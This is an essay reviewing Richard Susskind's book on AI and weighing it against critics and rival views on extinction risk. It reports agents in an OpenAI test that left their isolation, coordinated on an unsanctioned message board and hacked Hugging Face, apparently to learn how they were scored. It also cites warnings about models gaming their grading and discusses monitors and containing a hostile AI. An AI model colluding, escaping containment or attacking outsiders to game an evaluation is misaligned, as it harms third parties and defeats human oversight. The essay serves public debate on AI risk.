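Susskind tells Axiom that the book's central recommendation is "what-if-AGI" thinking, in which planners suppose that machines can already match people at every intellectual task and ask what follows. A health ministry planning to open a medical school in 2030, for example, would have to ask what the graduates would do if software diagnosed patients as well as they could. Applied to loss of control, the exercise would raise questions such as who has the authority to stop a dangerous system and which power stations people could still run by hand.

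He also wants national and international law to put into effect whatever people decide they want for humanity, "if necessary, emphatically and pre-emptively", as LLRX quotes him. Botsford reports that, because AI moves faster than parliaments, he calls for legislatures to produce laws in weeks rather than years. But according to Mlčáková, he also warns against rushing to regulate, making rules too narrow or too broad, and limiting the debate to what is technically possible today. Few legislatures could do all of this at once, since speed makes careless drafting more likely, and a treaty among rival states will take longer than a few weeks.

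The historian Janet Abbate complains that regulation is the only form of human oversight Susskind seriously considers and that he treats it "with deep ambivalence", in a review quoted in Naughton's *Abbate on Susskind on AI* (2026). She is right about the ambivalence, though a person can reasonably want laws and worry about bad ones. But Susskind has at least one other safeguard in mind, since Mlčáková lists building ethics, regulation and limits directly into AI systems among his proposals. This assumes that engineers know how to do it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about training, nobody does yet, and no company could be sure of obeying a law that required safe goals.

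Susskind tells Marr that the work needs "an army of our very best" economists, sociologists, lawyers, business people and policymakers, and that "this is our Apollo mission". He doesn't want technologists to run it alone, because most have little experience of ethics, lawmaking or public policy. The Apollo comparison conveys how much money and talent he has in mind, but it makes the task look easier than it is. NASA had funding from a single government and a goal that anyone could check, which was to land astronauts on the Moon and bring them home. Susskind's group would have to serve many governments, some of them rivals, and would first have to agree on what it was trying to achieve.

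## Since publication: critics, rival views and the events of 2026

Lawyers have been kinder to Susskind's book than scholars of computing have. The Law Gazette's review, *How to Think About AI*, gives it four stars out of five and defends him against an old jibe by noting that his forecast of the end of lawyers "came with a large question mark". The Publishers Weekly review, also titled *How to Think About AI*, calls the book a "just-detailed-enough overview". Botsford highlights his plans for the courts and his view that lawyers will have to rethink intellectual property law completely. In LLRX, Jerry Lawson recommends the book to people who write briefs or lobby politicians because it gives them enough clarity "to steer rather than drift".

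In "How not to think of AI", her early 2026 review of the book in *Metascience*, Janet Abbate complains that Susskind "leaves little room for human agency". She and Lawson may both be right, because they have different kinds of steering in mind. A solicitor who learns from Susskind that clients may soon do their own legal work with AI can retrain in time, but she still has no say in whether companies build that AI or who owns it.

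### Abbate's complaints

Abbate calls it "a book full of contradictions" in her concluding paragraph. She finds Susskind "both distrustful and admiring of the tech industry", and aware of AI's shortcomings yet uncritical of its promise to save humanity. John Naughton of Cambridge's Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy quotes that paragraph with approval and is ruder himself. He calls the book a "glib survey" and says Susskind has mastered "the art of skating quickly when traversing thin ice".

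Naughton was writing to Humanist, an online discussion group for scholars. Its editor, Willard McCarty (2026), agreed with him in *’ΑΙ’ is a forgetting* and added that writers like Susskind treat "AI" as a single thing. He has a point, since a recruitment program that marks women down has little in common with a hypothetical superintelligence except the name, and watching the program fail teaches us almost nothing about the superintelligence. But Susskind does at least distinguish between AI's possible futures, which is more than most popular writers do.

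The charge of contradiction is the easiest for Susskind to answer. In Axiom's podcast, *How to Think About AI*, he says people can be "coherently both optimistic and pessimistic", since AI isn't a football team that one has to support or oppose. His distrust of the industry is like that of a patient who admires a drug company's chemists but distrusts what the company says about side effects. In a passage from Morrison's review, *How to Think About AI*, he accuses technology leaders of pronouncing "too dogmatically" on ethics, social impact and regulation, which is not a criticism of their engineering.

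Abbate's complaint about agency is harder to answer. She writes that Susskind never urges readers to think about designing AI differently, or to imagine anyone but "giant, unaccountable corporations" in control of it. She overstates her case on design, because he wants engineers to build ethics and limits into AI systems, but she seems to be right about ownership. He worries about how few companies hold the data and the chips, but the remedies that reviewers report would restrain those companies rather than replace them with, say, a public laboratory run jointly by several governments. His main recommendation, to ask "what if AGI?", has the same limitation, because someone can take AGI's arrival as given and work out how to cope without asking whether anybody should build it.

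### Between the sceptics and the doomers

The science writer Philip Ball shares Abbate's distrust of the industry's hold on the debate. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect magazine in October 2026, he argued that AI companies had themselves imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. He was responding to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused the company and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, supported Coxon and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that this estimate was "not unreasonable".

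Ball does not propose a lower number, because he thinks that arguing over probabilities concedes too much. He believes it accepts the industry's picture of itself as a band of geniuses whose inventions are dangerous because they are so brilliant. He also objects to the idea that technical progress is practically a law of nature.

Susskind agrees with Ball that the public should not leave the subject to technologists. But he takes his timeline for AGI largely from people who work on AI. His hypothesis that humanity may exist to create its own replacement also comes close to the sense of inevitability that Ball dislikes.

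Ball explains why journalists listened to Coxon better than he shows that Coxon is wrong. A company's profit from a story gives people a reason to check it, but doesn't settle whether it is true. Ball himself mentions that Nick Bostrom and Stephen Hawking gave similar warnings years ago, and neither had an AI product to sell.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are at the opposite extreme. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they claim that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everybody. Jakub Kraus notes in his review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), that they give no firm date for this. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty under which governments would monitor most of the world's high-performance AI chips and shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence. Yudkowsky once told the *New York Times*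 columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI.

The book's claim depends on somebody building superintelligence. If there were only a 5% chance of that, extinction would be improbable even if superintelligence were certain to kill everyone, and Susskind could accept everything Yudkowsky and Soares say about the machines. But a chance that low is hard to reconcile with his views that AGI is probable and a shutdown of AI infeasible. To think extinction improbable, he has to believe that progress will stall between human level and superintelligence, that people have a good chance of making a superintelligence safe, or that they could contain a hostile one.

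Kraus gives some reasons to believe the last two. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution, which favoured survival and reproduction but left people craving ice cream. Kraus replies that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, run tests and make changes. He adds that today's AI could help researchers make the next generation safer, and that cheap AI monitors could check a suspect system's messages for signs of plotting.

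Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a method tested on systems too weak to kill everyone may fail on the first system that can, much as a spacecraft tested only on Earth may fail near Mars. Kraus thinks this assumes a sudden jump in ability, and that if AI improves in small steps, engineers should learn something about each generation by testing the one before it. Susskind needs arguments like Kraus's to support his view that disaster is improbable, but he seems to leave them to other writers.

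Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan hold views closer to Susskind's. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence.

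Susskind says something similar in the podcast, where he draws "a firm distinction" between a technology being available and people adopting it. One of his interviewers gives the example of airport scanners, which have been better than people at spotting knives and guns in luggage for over a decade but still have people sitting beside them. Susskind expects AI to do little more for lawyers over the next two or three years than make them more efficient. He differs from Kapoor and his co-authors about the 2030s, at least in emphasis, because he believes that most long-term claims about AI in law are "hugely understating its impact".

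| | How likely is extinction? | How soon? | What should people do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Near certain if anyone builds superintelligence with current techniques | No firm date | Agree a treaty to stop research that could lead to it |
| Susskind | Improbable, with no figure | Plan for AGI between 2030 and 2035 | Prepare for AGI, pass laws quickly, build limits into AI |
| Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan | They do not assume that superintelligence will come | Capabilities improve quickly, society changes more slowly | Reform institutions and make society more resilient |
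| Ball | He rejects the argument over probabilities | He questions the industry's whole story | Challenge that story |

Susskind's answer on likelihood is vague, because he could call extinction improbable whether he put the chance at 11% or at one in ten thousand. The 11% estimate would satisfy Hubinger's "more than 10%" and still mean that humanity will very probably survive the decade. A government would spend very different sums on the risk depending on which estimate it accepted.

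### What Susskind has said since

Susskind spent much of 2026 talking to lawyers. Axiom's *The Legal Profession Isn’t Ready for What's Coming* (2026) describes a talk he gave in London in June. He listed six possible futures for AI, which settles the reviewers' disagreement about how many there are. He introduced the sixth as the one that ruins the evening. It is the AI evolution hypothesis, which he now calls the replacement hypothesis.

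He also cited newer evidence for superintelligence, which he described as AI systems that outperform people and develop their own successors in a rapid chain reaction. He said Anthropic had reported that AI wrote nearly all the code in recent versions of its model Claude. Writing code is a large part of the work, but people may still decide what to build and judge whether it is good, and AI would have to do that too for the chain reaction to happen.

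Susskind told the audience that three dangers get too little attention: the loss of white-collar jobs, which could lead to serious unrest; the distortion of democracy by fake information; and the weaponisation of AI. According to Axiom, he said the closest analogy to AI is nuclear technology, because earlier enabling technologies brought risks but not existential ones.

The nuclear comparison works for deliberate attacks but much less well for loss of control, since a warhead has no aims and does nothing until somebody launches it. It is also hard to reconcile with Susskind's belief that nobody can shut AI down. Governments restrain the spread of nuclear weapons partly by tracking uranium and plutonium, and Yudkowsky and Soares want to track AI chips for much the same reason. If AI is like nuclear technology, Susskind should consider their proposal.

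His timetable has hardly moved. In June he said that many leading developers put AGI five to ten years away, the same range he gave in the book. Counted from 2026, that is 2031 to 2036, a year later than before. He is most likely repeating a round number, but a year of fast progress has not brought his forecast any closer. Axiom reports no probability for extinction and no change in his view that it is unlikely. He was blunt about preparation, though, saying that governments, businesses and lawyers were "sleepwalking".

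Susskind had tried to influence governments himself. In July 2024 the Commonwealth appointed him its Special Envoy for Justice and AI (*Commonwealth Secretary-General appoints Prof Richard Susskind Special Envoy for Justice and AI*, 2024). He told the London audience that the Commonwealth, with its 2.6 billion people, might be a way for its members to influence AI together. The Commonwealth could not have done more than influence AI, because neither the United States nor China is a member, and nearly all the companies with the most advanced models are in those two countries.

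He had left the post by September 2026, according to *The Future of Law* (2026), the Society for Computers and Law's announcement of his annual lecture. He gave the lecture the subtitle "What if AGI?", so planning for AGI is evidently still his main theme. The lecture coincided with a 30th anniversary edition of his book *The Future of Law*. In *OUP To Republish 30 Yr Ed of Susskind’s, THE FUTURE OF LAW* (2026), Susskind describes the past three decades of legal technology as "a warm-up".

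### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, sixteen months after the book came out, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of these agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps by themselves. The independent evaluator METR published its findings in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

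Restraint failed here, but this was not loss of control in the full sense, and it was a long way from extinction. People could still investigate the agents a few weeks later, which they could hardly have done after a takeover. The agents were also taking a cybersecurity test, so hacking was close to the work OpenAI had set them.

The break-in nevertheless gives Susskind a believable account of how AI might do serious damage by accident, which his argument had lacked. These agents attacked an outside company, apparently for information about their marks, with no terrorist or hostile state behind them. More capable agents with a more ambitious aim might do far more damage for equally mundane reasons, though how much more is still a guess.

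It is also relevant to Kraus's argument with Yudkowsky and Soares, who tell a story about an AI called Sable. In the story, Sable launches cyberattacks that intelligence agencies blame on human hackers, and starts a plague that nobody traces to AI. Kraus found it implausible that the world would be so unobservant.

So far he looks right. Investigators traced the Hugging Face attack to AI agents and published an account of it within weeks. This is only modestly reassuring, because nobody knows how many attacks have gone unnoticed.

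Slow adoption of AI by law firms or hospitals would not have helped, because the agents escaped from a developer's own test. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's other advice, on resilience, applies more directly. They call it the most neglected defence against AI risks, and stronger security at Hugging Face might have kept the agents out however badly OpenAI had contained them.

### Christiano's three years

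In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), he worries that developers reward models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. Agents that break into another company to find out about their grading fit that description.

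Christiano's three years end in November 2029. That is before Susskind's earliest date for AGI, and more than five years before the end of the decade he thinks people have for deciding. If Christiano is right, a government that follows Susskind's advice and prepares for the early 2030s will be too late.

Christiano may well be wrong. "High" could mean 20% or 60%, and one expert's forecast is much weaker evidence than an event. He was talking about takeover, which need not kill anyone, though a permanent one would still be an existential catastrophe. Ball could fairly add that Christiano belongs to the circle of insiders whose authority Ball questions. That is a reason to be wary of his three-year figure, but less of a reason to ignore the gaming of tests, which outsiders such as METR can check for themselves.

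Susskind expects human supervision to stop making sense as AI approaches AGI, but the July agents got past their restraints without the full range of human abilities. They only had to be numerous, good at hacking and able to reach one another. The break-in and the warning don't show when AGI will arrive. But even if he is right that it is five or ten years away, people may not have reliable control of AI while they decide what to do about it.
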